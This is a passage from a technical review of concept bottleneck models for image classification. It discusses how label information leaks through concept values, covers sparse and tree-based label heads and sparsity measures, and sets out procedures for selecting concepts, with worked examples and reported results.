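In the earlier illustration, annotators recorded a concept c twice, and the head recovered an unannotated property u by subtracting one copy from the other with large weights. The two weights added up to 1, W² was the sum of their squares, and the lowest joint loss for given weights was λ/(W² + λ). With an L2 penalty, training minimises

$$\frac{\lambda}{W^2+\lambda}+\mu W^2$$

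Setting the derivative with respect to W² to zero gives

$$W^2=\sqrt{\lambda/\mu}-\lambda$$

Two weights that add up to 1 cannot have a W² below ½, so the optimum is ½ if the formula gives less than that. When the formula gives more than ½, the share of u that reaches the prediction is 1 − √(λμ).

| λ | μ | W² | Head weights | Share of u in the prediction | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
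| 1 | 0.01 | 9 | 2.56 and −1.56 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.44 or more | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 21.6 | 3.75 and −2.75 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.09 or more | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

At λ = 1, a penalty of 0.25 stops the subtraction, but half of u still reaches the label. No L2 penalty can bring that share below 0.33, because the encoder adds some u to both copies and even equal weights pass it on. The leak becomes easier to notice, however, because the concept error is more than twice as large as with the weak penalty.

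The penalty also makes the concept weight λ effective again, because without a penalty, larger head weights can undo any increase in λ. With μ fixed at 0.01, raising λ from 1 to 10 lowers the share from 0.90 to 0.68. Strengthening the penalty at λ = 10 lowers it further, to 0.05.

By contrast, an L1 penalty makes the weights exactly 1 and 0 when λ = 1 and ν is at least 0.25. Increasing ν further changes nothing, because the absolute weights already add up to their minimum of 1. This sparser head is easier to read but leaks more, since the share of u is 0.50, compared with 0.33 for equal weights.

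The calculation fixes the sum of the two weights at 1, so c keeps its full influence. An actual penalty also shrinks that sum, which weakens the legitimate contribution of c.

### How large logits cancel the penalty

The example uses squared error, which ties each concept value to the scale of its annotation. Logits trained with cross-entropy have no fixed scale. If the encoder's logits become ten times larger and the head's weights ten times smaller, every label score stays the same, but the L1 penalty falls to a tenth and the L2 penalty to a hundredth.

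The concept loss does little to prevent this. For a present concept, raising the logit from 2 to 20 reduces the loss from 0.13 to almost zero. If the encoder wrongly predicts an absent concept, the same change raises the loss from 2.1 to 20, but at λ = 0.01 that adds only 0.18 to the joint loss. A large network may also make very few concept mistakes on its training images. A penalty on the head therefore needs concept values with a bounded or normalised scale.

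A sigmoid bounds the concept values passed to the head. In the earlier comparison of logits of 8 and 5, the head then needs a weight difference of about 470 to multiply the odds between two labels by 20. With weights of 235 and −235, an L2 penalty with μ = 0.001 would add 110 to the loss, about 20 times the initial label loss for 200 species. The penalty does little to discourage leakage in the middle of the range. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6 produce the same effect with a weight difference of only 8.6, which adds 0.04 to the loss. The concept loss has to discourage that kind of leakage, so the penalty still needs to be combined with a sufficiently large λ.

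Normalisation subtracts each concept's mean over the training data and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose half the photographs lack a concept and get a logit of −6.5 for it, while the rest get 5 or 8 equally often. After normalisation, the gap between 5 and 8 becomes 0.46, however much the encoder scales up its logits. For this gap to multiply the odds of one label over another by 20, the head's weights for the two labels must differ by about 6.6. The encoder therefore can't get around a limit on the head's weights by scaling up its logits, but normalisation leaves far more room for leakage than a sigmoid does.

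Normalisation can also weaken the penalty when a concept hardly varies. In the odd-or-even test of Mahinpei and colleagues, neither annotated concept ever occurred. Dividing the encoder's outputs by their tiny standard deviation would scale the leftover variation up to that of a real concept, and a penalised head could then use it with small weights. Concepts with almost no variation in the training data are better left out of the head.

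### Sparse heads on a frozen encoder

When the encoder is already trained and fixed, a penalty changes only which concept values the head uses and how strongly. The values stay the same, and so do their CTL and ICL scores.

Most work on sparse heads takes this route. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) freeze an existing image network. They use GPT-3, a language model, to propose concepts for each label, and train a linear layer to map the network's features to concept values that follow CLIP's similarity scores. They then freeze that layer too and fit the head with an elastic net, setting α to 0.99 so that the penalty is almost pure L1. They choose the penalty's strength so that each label has between 25 and 35 non-zero weights. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, that is fewer than 1% of the 4,505 available concepts.

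The table compares label accuracies in percent. The sparse standard network has equally few non-zero weights per label, but its head directly uses the image network's unnamed features. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs of 100 kinds of objects, and Places365 contains photographs of scenes.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 88.8 | 70.1 | 76.7 | 48.6 | 76.1 |
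| Sparse standard network | 83.0 | 58.3 | 76.0 | 38.5 | 74.4 |
| Label-free CBM | 86.4 | 65.1 | 74.3 | 43.7 | 72.0 |

The label-free CBM is two to five points less accurate than the standard network, which is an acceptable loss for a sparse head. It beats the sparse standard network on three datasets. One likely reason is that each concept value is a weighted sum of all the network's features, so 30 concept values can draw on much more of the image than 30 single features. The accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts match their names.

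### Comparing models at the same sparsity

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, turn sparsity into a common yardstick. For a head with C labels and k concepts, they define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of non-zero weights per label:

$$\mathrm{NEC}=\frac1C\sum_{y=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf 1\{w_{yj}\neq 0\}$$

The number of effective concepts (NEC) was proposed as a measure because a dense head on a large enough set of random, untrained concept values can match a standard network's accuracy. Comparing models at the same low NEC should reduce the accuracy a head can gain this way. To reach a target NEC, the procedure starts with the strongest penalty, relaxes it in small steps, and keeps the head whose NEC is closest to the target. It then removes the smallest weights until the NEC matches the target exactly.

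A low NEC also makes short explanations more faithful to the model's decisions. Interfaces often list only the five concepts that contribute most to a decision, even when the head uses hundreds. Srivastava and colleagues tested the effect of this on the bird data by deleting all but the five largest weights for each species. This changed 49% of predictions for the label-free CBM, and 81% and 98% for two other models without a limit on NEC. For their own VLG-CBM, trained to an NEC of 5, it changed only 0.12%.

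VLG-CBM gets its concept annotations from an object detector that searches images for phrases generated by a language model. The next table compares its label accuracy at an NEC of 5 with that of a label-free CBM and a layer of random concept values. Each column is labeled with the image network that supplied the features.

| Concept layer | CIFAR-10, CLIP | CUB, CLIP | CUB, network trained on bird species | ImageNet, network trained on ImageNet |
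|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.6 | 25.4 | 68.9 | 41.5 |
| Label-free CBM | 84.1 | 31.4 | 53.5 | 60.3 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6 | 60.4 | 75.8 | 73.2 |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that an NEC of 5 controls leakage, because random concepts do much worse at that setting than with a dense head. The bird results support this only for CLIP's general-purpose features. With features from a network already trained on the species, random concepts reached 68.9% and beat the label-free CBM by 15 points. These features probably separate the species so well that the fitting procedure can find a few useful mixtures for each species among the 512 random ones. A jointly trained encoder also learns from the label, so its features resemble these more than CLIP's, and a low NEC gives less protection against leakage than the CLIP results suggest.

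Another possible explanation for VLG-CBM's own accuracy is that its annotation procedure looks for a concept only in images of the labels for which the language model proposed it. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used the same procedure with random words as concepts and came close to a standard network's 76.7% accuracy on the birds, with only one or two concepts per prediction. A word marked as present only in photographs of one species is nearly equivalent to the species name.

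When De Santis and colleagues searched for every concept in all images, accuracy dropped for both random words and real concepts, and real concepts did only slightly better than random words at high sparsity. No restriction on the head can prevent this kind of leakage, because a single weight on a single concept is enough to predict the label if the concept's value encodes it.

### Number of contributing concepts

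NEC is restrictive when there are few labels. With three labels and an NEC of 5, the head can use at most 15 concepts, even though one label may cover very different images. De Santis and colleagues give the example of a pineapple, which may be peeled or growing in a field. A model could need many concepts to recognise pineapples in general but only a few for any one photograph.

They therefore count concepts per decision. The contribution of concept j to label y is |w_yj z_j|, the absolute value of the weight times the normalised logit. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to at least a fraction τ of the total, averaged over images and labels. De Santis and colleagues set τ to 0.95. If six concepts contribute 4, 3, 2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to a score, the first three supply 90% of the total and the first four supply 96%, so this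 decision counts as 4, whereas NEC counts all six weights.

De Santis and colleagues used NCC to test a CBM that takes its concepts from a standard network's features, which a language model that can read images names and annotates. On the birds it reached 73.7% accuracy at an NCC of 5, compared with 69.1% for VLG-CBM with annotations from all images. At an NCC of about 10 or more, however, random words did about as well as the real concepts. Even at low NCC, models trained on random words scored far above chance, and De Santis and colleagues accept that sparsity alone does not eliminate leakage.

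NEC is more useful for someone who wants to read a table of head weights, because a head with a low NCC may still have hundreds of non-zero weights. NCC suits someone who reviews decisions one at a time, but it leaves up to 5% of the total contribution uncounted, which can be enough to decide between two labels with similar scores.

### Clarity

Neither count shows whether the few concepts behind a decision are actually present in the image. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, combine three quantities in a measure of the same name. Sparsity S is the average share of concepts that are inactive for an image. Precision P is the share of active concepts that the annotators marked as present, and A is the label accuracy. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

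$$\mathrm{Clarity}=\frac{3}{1/S+1/P+1/A}$$

A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low. Here S counts inactive concepts in an image, whereas NEC counts weights in the head, so a model can be sparse by one measure but not by the other.

Two of their bird models show what the measure adds. Both used the same method to select a small set of active concepts for each photograph, but one took its concept values from CLIP's similarity scores and the other from a predictor trained on the annotations.

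| Concept values | Label accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 76.4% | 0.956 | 0.182 | 0.38 |
| Trained predictor | 77.5% | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.72 |

The two models are almost equally accurate and sparse, but fewer than one in five of the CLIP model's active concepts were in the photograph, compared with more than half of the other model's.

Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people lists of active concepts and asked them to judge whether the model had classified the image correctly. Average trust in a model had a correlation of 0.97 with its Clarity and 0.94 with precision alone. The published p-values correspond to a sample of only eight models, which is too few to conclude that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does.

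Clarity does not detect leakage in soft values that lie on the correct side of the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the two soft 3dshapes models described earlier, both with perfect concept accuracy, would have identical precision and sparsity, although one leaks far more than the other. Clarity can find concepts that are plainly wrong, but the others still need an intervention test.

### When the head is too simple

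A linear head adds up separate contributions, but the true rule may depend on combinations. Suppose that a knee's score is 1 if it has both a bone spur and a narrowed joint space, and 0 otherwise, and that the two signs are independent and each present in half of the knees. The best linear head on the true values computes −0.25 + 0.5 × spur + 0.5 × narrowing, which is always off by 0.25. A jointly trained encoder can remove the error by shifting its values:

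| True spur | True narrowing | Learned spur value | Learned narrowing value | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Every output is now correct, and every concept value is still on the right side of 0.5. A spur adds a whole point if the joint space is narrow and nothing otherwise, but the encoder applies that condition, so the head's weights make it look as if a spur adds half a point to any knee. A radiologist who enters the true values for a knee with both signs gets 0.75 instead of 1. The full shift is only worthwhile at a low λ, but a higher λ makes the shift smaller without removing it.

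This mechanism is consistent with the results of Parisini and colleagues, who found extra leakage in seven of nine comparisons when they used a linear head for a non-linear rule. The mismatch was largest on their tabular dataset, where the accuracy of a linear head trained on the true concepts fell from 100% to 68.7%.

A head that is too simple also limits how much interventions can help, which may explain why correcting the concepts helped less when Koh and colleagues gave their knee models a linear head. Before any intervention, the linear and three-layer heads were about equally accurate, perhaps because the encoder's mistakes caused most of the error and hid the difference between the heads. As a user corrects the concepts, the error can fall no lower than that of an oracle with the same kind of head. The three-layer oracle has an error of 0.16, and fitting a linear oracle on the knee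 data would show whether the linear oracle's error is much higher.

Sparsity can cause the same problem in joint training. If an L1 penalty removes the weight on the concept "bone spurs of the tibia", the encoder can learn to mix evidence of those spurs into the value for spurs of the femur, which still has a weight. The label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and the model of De Santis and colleagues avoid this by freezing the encoder before fitting the sparse head. This order is safer because a frozen encoder cannot compensate for what the head lacks.

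### Decision trees as label heads

A decision tree can represent combinations of concepts and is still readable, because each prediction follows a short series of yes-or-no questions. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Angelos Ragkousis and Sonali Parbhoo use a tree to find the decisions that rely on leaked information.

They first fit a tree to the true concept values and set a minimum number of training examples for each leaf, the end point of a series of questions. This global tree cannot contain leakage. At each leaf they then try to grow a further tree under the same minimum. It receives the encoder's probabilities for the concepts that led to that leaf and the true values of all other concepts. The global tree had already stopped splitting this group, so any new split must use information in the probabilities that the binary values lack. If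 a split divides a group of n examples into groups of n₁ and n₂, its information gain estimates the leakage it uses:

$$\mathrm{IG}=H(y)-\Big[\frac{n_1}{n}H(y_1)+\frac{n_2}{n}H(y_2)\Big]$$

where H(y), H(y₁) and H(y₂) are the label entropies in the whole group and in its two parts.

In one example, the bird model had only 45 of its 112 concepts, and the global tree could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The additional tree separated them by testing whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was above 70%. A user can see that this one decision depends on how confident the encoder is and can choose to stop at the global tree.

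The method also shows how separate and joint training differ. Ragkousis and Parbhoo classified handwritten sixes, eights and nines from binned measurements of length, thickness and width, which gave a global tree with 15 leaves. With a separately trained encoder, three leaves split further. At the leaf with the largest gain, accuracy rose from 45% to 58% and the split provided 0.23 bits of information. With a jointly trained encoder, six leaves split further, and accuracy at the same leaf rose to 81%. The split there provided 0.97 bits, nearly enough to separate two equally common labels completely.

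On all ten digits and a longer list of measurements, the table gives the overall accuracy of the combined trees in percent.

| Source of the probabilities in the added splits | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (global tree only) | 47.2 |
| Separately trained encoder | 49.6 |
| Joint training, λ = 100 | 50.7 |
| Joint training, λ = 1 | 67.3 |
| Joint training, λ = 0.1 | 83.2 |

The global tree always learns from the true concepts, so most of the 36-point gain at λ = 0.1 probably comes from the added splits. Only a small part of this gain remains at λ = 100.

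Splitting on a probability can sometimes be justified. Ragkousis and Parbhoo calibrate the separately trained encoder's probabilities, so a value of 60% can reflect real doubt about a half-hidden breast. They leave a joint encoder's probabilities uncalibrated because these no longer represent the encoder's confidence in the concept, which makes splitting on them harder to justify.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo acknowledge that the combined tree becomes hard to survey on very large datasets. A tree may also fit the concept-to-label rule poorly. With hard values for the 45 bird concepts, the tree reached 46.5%, while a small neural network that produces logical rules reached 56.1%. In joint training, a gap that large would encourage leakage, but Ragkousis and Parbhoo train the encoder jointly with a linear head and add the trees afterwards.

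*Concept Flow Models* (2026) describes another tree-structured head, in which each branching point has its own set of concepts. With d-dimensional image features, a single flat layer can distinguish linearly separable labels using on the order of d random concepts. A hierarchy with m branching points needs about m times as many, because each point needs its own set. This makes it harder to gain accuracy from arbitrary concepts. The argument does not extend to joint training, where the encoder's values are far from random and one value per branching point could be enough to leak the label.

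### Choosing a head

How flexible the label head should be depends on how the true concepts determine the label. A developer can find this out before training any encoder by comparing concept oracles of increasing flexibility. A reasonable series starts with a linear head, then adds products of pairs of concepts, and ends with a decision tree and a small neural network.

If the linear head does about as well as the neural network, the linear head is the natural choice. If it does clearly worse, adding the relevant products of concepts as inputs keeps the rule readable. In the knee example above, one extra input, spur × narrowing, makes the head exact, so the encoder no longer has to shift its values to fit the labels. The ten knee concepts form only 45 pairs, but the 112 bird concepts form 6,216, so a larger set needs an L1 penalty to select among the pairs. A tree is better when the label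 depends on longer combinations of concepts. If even the neural network does badly, the annotated concepts probably lack the necessary information, and changing the head will not supply it.

The test is less informative on the bird data, where every species has fixed concept values and a simple head can reach perfect accuracy. A better test there is to lower the NEC step by step and note where accuracy on the true concepts starts to fall, since any sparser head is too simple for the task.

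Once the form of the head is chosen, the safest way to restrict its weights is to freeze the encoder and then fit the head with an elastic net on normalised or bounded concept values. A developer who needs joint training should pass probabilities to the head, use an L2 penalty, and raise λ along with the penalty. In either case, a useful baseline is a head with the same form and NEC, trained on random concept values computed from the same image features. If this baseline is nearly as accurate as the real model, the restriction on the head is too weak for the model's accuracy to be evidence that the named concepts matter.

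## Reducing the number of concepts and selecting the relevant ones

A wider concept layer restricts the label head less. With enough soft values, even meaningless ones, the head can reconstruct the features that the encoder started from. Removing concepts makes this harder. But if the label depends on a removed concept, leakage reduces the joint training loss more, so a developer needs to know which concepts aren't needed to predict the label.

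### Random concepts on handwritten digits

Mahinpei and colleagues measured how much information meaningless concepts can carry. They took 500 images each of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and trained models to tell odd from even. They defined each concept by giving every pixel a random weight between 0 and 1, and marked the concept as present in an image if the weighted sum of its pixel values fell below a random threshold. A concept is therefore present when the image lies on one side of a random hyperplane in the 784-dimensional space of pixel values.

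They trained an encoder on these annotations, froze it, and fitted one head to its soft values and another to hard values. The table gives mean accuracies over ten runs, in percent. The last two columns split the gain over chance (50%) between the two sources.

| Random concepts | Hard values | Soft values | Gain from hard values | Added by soft values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
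| 2 | 65.3 | 71.6 | 15.3 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.2 | 80.6 | 22.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2 | 89.7 | 28.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 | 28.3 | 14.1 |

A similar network that received all 784 pixels reached 99%.

Only the last column measures leakage. With 100 concepts, leakage accounts for a third of the gain over chance. The hard values account for the rest because the concepts are related to the label, although nobody chose them for the task.

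How the concepts were built probably explains much of that relation. All the pixel weights are positive, so each sum mostly measures how much ink an image contains, and zeros and sixes usually contain more ink than ones and sevens. A single concept helps little because its threshold can fall anywhere between the smallest and largest sums, where it may separate only a few images from the rest. Many concepts divide the amount of ink into fine steps. Hard accuracy then levels off at about 78%, which may be close to the best accuracy achievable from the amount of ink alone. Random weights of both signs would have been a cleaner test.

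Soft accuracy keeps rising because a soft value also encodes the distance to its hyperplane. The 100 hyperplanes are tilted slightly differently, so the differences between their soft values depend on where the ink is. A head can magnify those differences, much as in the earlier example with one concept annotated twice.

### When the width approaches the number of features

Many recent CBMs compute their concept values with a single linear layer on top of a frozen image network. For these models, Srivastava and colleagues proved how wide the layer has to be before it restricts nothing. Let the network describe an image by d features z, and let the concept layer compute k values W_c z, where the entries of W_c are random numbers from a normal distribution. Take any linear score w·z + b that a classifier could compute directly from the features. The best linear head on the random concepts reproduces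 that score with an expected squared error of

$$E(k)\le\begin{cases}v_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 & k<d\\[4pt] 0 & k\ge d\end{cases}$$

where v_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction.

A head with weights u on the concept values computes u·(W_c z), which is the same as a direct classifier on the features z with weights W_cᵀu. With k random concepts, those weights can be any vector in a k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional feature space. Once k reaches d, the subspace is the whole space and the head can reproduce every linear classifier exactly. With fewer concepts, the head loses the part of a classifier's weight vector w that lies outside the subspace, which on average accounts for a fraction 1 − k/d of w's squared length.

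Accuracy stays much higher than the bound suggests because a prediction is correct as long as the right label scores highest, and because image features vary mostly in a few directions. In *Concept Flow Models*, Ya Wang and Adrian Paschke used random English phrases as concepts for CIFAR-10, with features from CLIP. A flat CBM with 60 of these phrases reached 89.2% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a linear classifier on all 512 features.

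*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared bird attributes written by GPT-3 with random phrases of one to five words for classifying 200 bird species. With 512 concepts, as many as CLIP has features, the random phrases were just as accurate. With 256 they lost little accuracy, but with 64 they lost a lot. De Santis and colleagues therefore warn that random concepts can do about as well as meaningful ones once the number of concepts reaches about half the feature dimension. The CIFAR-10 result shows that this can happen with far fewer concepts on the easier task of telling ten kinds of objects apart, so the random baseline has to use the same number of concepts as the real model and run on the same task.

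Yan and colleagues also tried phrases that differed only in colour, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings", which did worse than random phrases in a wide layer and better in a narrow one. They suggest that the text embeddings of random phrases are nearly at right angles to one another, which preserves the image features, while those of similar phrases point in similar directions. Strictly, any 512 linearly independent directions preserve all the information, but a head needs very large weights to recover it from directions that are almost the same.

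Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that if the concept layer and the head are both linear, their product is a single linear map from features to labels, whatever the concepts are called. Such models exceeded 85% accuracy on the 100 categories of ImageNet100 when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. The argument holds only if the concept layer is wide, because with k concepts the combined map has a rank of at most k.

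The proposed remedy, a non-linear concept encoder, stops the two layers from merging. Soft values can still leak, as they did in the digit experiment, where the encoder was also non-linear.

A sparse head makes it harder to copy a classifier, because copying one generally takes non-zero weights on all the concepts. With an NEC of 5, each label uses only about five. But training can still select any five concepts in the layer, and there are about 290 billion ways to pick five out of 512, compared with 15,504 ways to pick five out of 20. More combinations make it more likely that one happens to suit a label, so narrowing the layer is still useful when the head is sparse.

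These thresholds assume a frozen encoder, so they don't prevent shortcut learning in a jointly trained model. In the knee experiment, one jointly trained unit was enough to encode a general severity score.

### What happens when a needed concept goes missing

Srivastava and colleagues warn that a small concept set may lack something important. When Parisini and colleagues removed about a third of the concepts, leakage rose in eight of nine comparisons, most clearly at low and intermediate λ.

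Their dSprites task shows how much damage an apparently sensible removal can do. The label depends on different concepts for different shapes. For squares and ellipses, it depends on size and rotation, and for hearts on horizontal and vertical position. Each of these four concepts is present about half the time. Parisini and colleagues removed the two position concepts. A head trained on the remaining true values can still label every square and ellipse, but for hearts it has to guess among four equally likely labels. Its best possible accuracy is

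$$\tfrac23+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac34$$

which agrees with the 74.9% that they measured.

The concept that separates hearts from the other shapes carries 0.92 bit of information about the label. Size and rotation carry 0.67 bit each, since they matter for two thirds of the images, and the two position concepts carry 0.33 bit each. Ranking the five concepts by information and cutting the bottom two would have removed the position concepts, as Parisini and colleagues did.

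In joint training, the label loss therefore pulls hardest on the concept values of hearts, whose labels the remaining concepts cannot settle.

Parisini and colleagues removed only concepts that appear in the labelling rules. Their result is therefore evidence against removing needed concepts, but it does not show what happens when a developer removes unneeded ones. In the illustration with a duplicated concept, removing the second copy reduces leakage because the head can no longer subtract one copy from the other.

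### A selection procedure

With annotated concepts, a developer can make the selection before training any encoder. The concept oracle supplies the test for when to stop.

Concept selection starts by estimating, from the true annotations, the information I(c_j; y) that each concept carries about the label. Ranking concepts by their learned values instead would favor those whose values leak label information, although learned values are easier to obtain for unannotated images. In the one-concept knee models, such a ranking would have put first the concept whose learned value gave the lowest error, but this concept was one of the two least informative according to the oracle.

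The ranking can mislead on data like the birds, where every photograph of a species has the same concept values. There, I(c_j; y) equals the entropy of the concept, so a concept present in half of the species ranks highest, whatever it describes. A concept present in 10 of 200 species carries only 0.29 bit, although it may be the only one that separates two similar birds. A low rank is therefore a reason to examine a concept further, but the dSprites example shows that it is not enough reason to remove it.

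The developer next looks for near-duplicates by computing the normalised mutual information R(c_i, c_j) from the ICL score for each pair of concepts, again on true values. If two concepts nearly always occur together, the developer normally keeps the one with more information about the label, but may keep the other if its annotations are better.

Wang and Paschke have no annotations, so they compare the concepts' names. They discard a concept if its text embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of an earlier concept, and any concept that contains the name of a label. But concepts with similar names are not always redundant. "Red belly" and "orange belly", for example, may separate two species, so co-occurrence in the annotations is the better test when annotations are available.

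The developer then fits a sparse head to the true values of the remaining concepts, relaxing the L1 penalty step by step as for a target NEC, and records the order in which concepts enter. With many labels, an ordinary L1 penalty does this poorly, because a concept stays in the model as long as a single label uses it. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, found that a label-free CBM for ImageNet, whose head has very few weights per label, still used 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts for an average image. A penalty on all of a concept's weights together,

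$$\nu\sum_j\sqrt{\sum_y w_{yj}^2}$$

removes a concept from every label at once.

For each set along this path, the developer refits the oracle without the penalty and measures its accuracy on held-out data. The refit is needed because the penalty also shrinks the useful weights, which can lower accuracy before any needed concept is removed. The developer goes from the widest set to the narrowest and chooses the last one before accuracy starts to fall. Repeating the test with a more flexible head is worthwhile because a concept may matter only in combination with others.

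### Selection on learned values

Most published selection methods work on learned values because they start from thousands of concepts that nobody has annotated. Yan and colleagues train a small number of vectors in CLIP's embedding space to separate the labels, with a penalty that keeps them close to the region text embeddings occupy. They then replace each vector with the nearest attribute from a list written by GPT-3. A linear head identified 60.3% of the bird photographs with 32 attributes and 65.2% with 312.

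With 32 human-annotated attributes, accuracy was 9.8%. Yan and colleagues attribute the poor results of human annotations to noise. But they picked the human attributes by how confidently annotators had marked them across all the photographs, which favours common attributes over distinctive ones. Their own 32 values are also continuous similarity scores along directions learned to separate the species. Some of the advantage may therefore be leakage, and we can't tell how much from the accuracies.

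The same doubt applies to a comparison by Wang and Paschke. They fit an L1-penalised classifier to CLIP's similarity scores, sum each concept's absolute weights over all labels, and keep the concepts with the largest totals. The table lists the label accuracy, in percent, of this method and four alternatives. UCF101 is a dataset of human actions.

| Selection method | CIFAR-10 | UCF101 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
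| Random choice | 81.3 | 81.8 | 57.5 |
| Highest similarity to the images | 83.8 | 80.9 | 52.1 |
| Most orthogonal embeddings | 79.3 | 77.5 | 61.6 |
| Greedy choice of distinctive and varied concepts | 87.2 | 83.3 | 59.7 |
| L1-penalised classifier | 92.3 | 85.4 | 65.8 |

Choosing the concepts most similar to the images did worse than a random choice on two of the three datasets. Wang and Paschke explain that this method picks redundant concepts. The success of the L1 method suggests that it would also work well on true annotations, where leakage cannot cause a concept to be selected.

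For concept sets without annotations, Tapli and colleagues propose a score that a developer can compute before training. They normalise CLIP-style similarity scores, convert each image's scores into probabilities over the concepts, and compute the entropy. A low average entropy means that only a few concepts score highly for each image. A second version first averages the similarity scores over all images with the same label. The entropy score can help compare two concept lists of the same length, but it doesn't show how many concepts to remove, because the highest possible entropy for k concepts is ln k, which falls as concepts are removed, whether or not the label needs them.

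### A worked selection

Suppose a knee counts as severe if it has a bone spur, or if it has both a narrowed joint space and hardened bone. The three signs are independent, and each is present in half of the knees. The dataset also contains a second radiologist's reading of the spur, which agrees with the first in 95% of cases, and records whether the x-ray shows a left knee, which is irrelevant to severity. The last column gives invented results for a jointly trained encoder that leaks.

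| Concept | Information about the label, true values (bits) | Information about the label, learned values (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Bone spur | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Bone spur, second reading | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Narrowed joint space | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Hardened bone | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Left knee | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The two spur readings share 0.71 bit of information out of a possible 1, and no other pair shares any. The second reading carries less information about the label, so the developer drops it. The spur enters first on the L1 path. Narrowing and hardened bone follow at about the same penalty because they play the same role in the rule. "Left knee" stays out unless chance correlations in a small sample bring it in.

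The next table gives the accuracy of the refitted oracle and the uncertainty about the label that remains when the head is given the true concept values.

| Concepts kept | Oracle accuracy | Remaining uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 100% | 0 |
| Spur, narrowing, hardened bone | 100% | 0 |
| Spur, narrowing | 87.5% | 0.25 |
| Spur | 87.5% | 0.41 |
| None | 62.5% | 0.95 |

Removing hardened bone lowers accuracy, so the selection stops at three concepts. A developer who had started with few concepts and added more might have stopped too early, because adding narrowing to the spur doesn't improve accuracy until hardened bone is included too. Adding narrowing does reduce the remaining uncertainty from 0.41 to 0.25 bit, which is a good reason to track the oracle's cross-entropy loss as well as its accuracy.

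The remaining uncertainty is also the maximum label information that an encoder could leak beyond what the true concepts provide. With the spur as the only concept, the encoder could reduce the label loss by encoding up to 0.41 bit of extra label information in the spur's value.

A developer who ranked the concepts by learned values would have removed two needed signs and kept "left knee" and the two spur readings. These three include the concept that leaks most. An oracle with them is 87.5% accurate and leaves 0.41 bit unexplained, the same as an oracle with the spur alone.

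### Selecting concepts for each input

A concept that matters for some images may be irrelevant to others, so a model can also make a new selection for every input. Schrodi and colleagues do this with a gate between the concept values and the head:

$$\pi_j(x)=\max\big(0,\ \hat c_j(x)-o_j\big)$$

Each concept has its own learned offset o_j. If the offset is 0.8, the gate passes 0.3 to the head for a concept value of 1.1 and 0 for a value of 0.6. A penalty on the gate's outputs keeps most of them at zero, and a second penalty keeps the head's weights sparse. Dropout randomly switches off some concepts during training so that the head does not rely on a single one.

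The concepts come from an automatic factorisation of a frozen network's activations, without annotations. The table shows the average number of concepts the head used per image, and the label accuracy with and without the gate and dropout.

| Dataset | Concepts available | Used per image | Accuracy with gate | Accuracy without gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3,000 | 21 | 79.0% | 79.6% |
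| CUB | 200 | 81 | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| Places365 | 1,825 | 51 | 50.9% | 51.9% |

Someone inspecting the ImageNet model has 21 concepts to check instead of 3,000, and accuracy drops by only about half a point. In the bird data, 81 concepts per image are still too many to read.

The gate reduces the number of concepts used in each decision but does little to limit information. The choice of which 21 concepts pass out of 3,000 can itself carry up to about 177 bits, while naming one of 1,000 labels takes only 10. Schrodi and colleagues also train the offsets on the label, so a concept's gate opens where that helps the prediction, whether or not a person would say the concept is present.

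If the concepts are annotated and their values are soft, a developer could instead fix every offset at 0.5. The head would then receive zero for an absent concept even if its value had drifted from 0.02 to 0.4, and the label loss could not raise that value while it was below 0.5. The head would still receive differences among present concepts, since 0.6 and 0.95 become 0.1 and 0.45.

### Hierarchical concept layers

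Concept Flow Models make the selection depend on a tree of labels. Wang and Paschke average CLIP's image features for each label, repeatedly merge the most similar groups, and remove branching points that separate their groups poorly. For CIFAR-10, the first branching point separates animals from vehicles. Each branching point has its own concepts, which the L1 method selects from candidates for the labels below it. A small linear head at each point converts the concept values into probabilities for the branches. The score of a label is the product of the probabilities along its path, times a learned correction b_y:

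$$p(y\mid x)=b_y\prod_{v\,\in\,\text{path}(y)}p(\text{branch towards }y\mid x,v)$$

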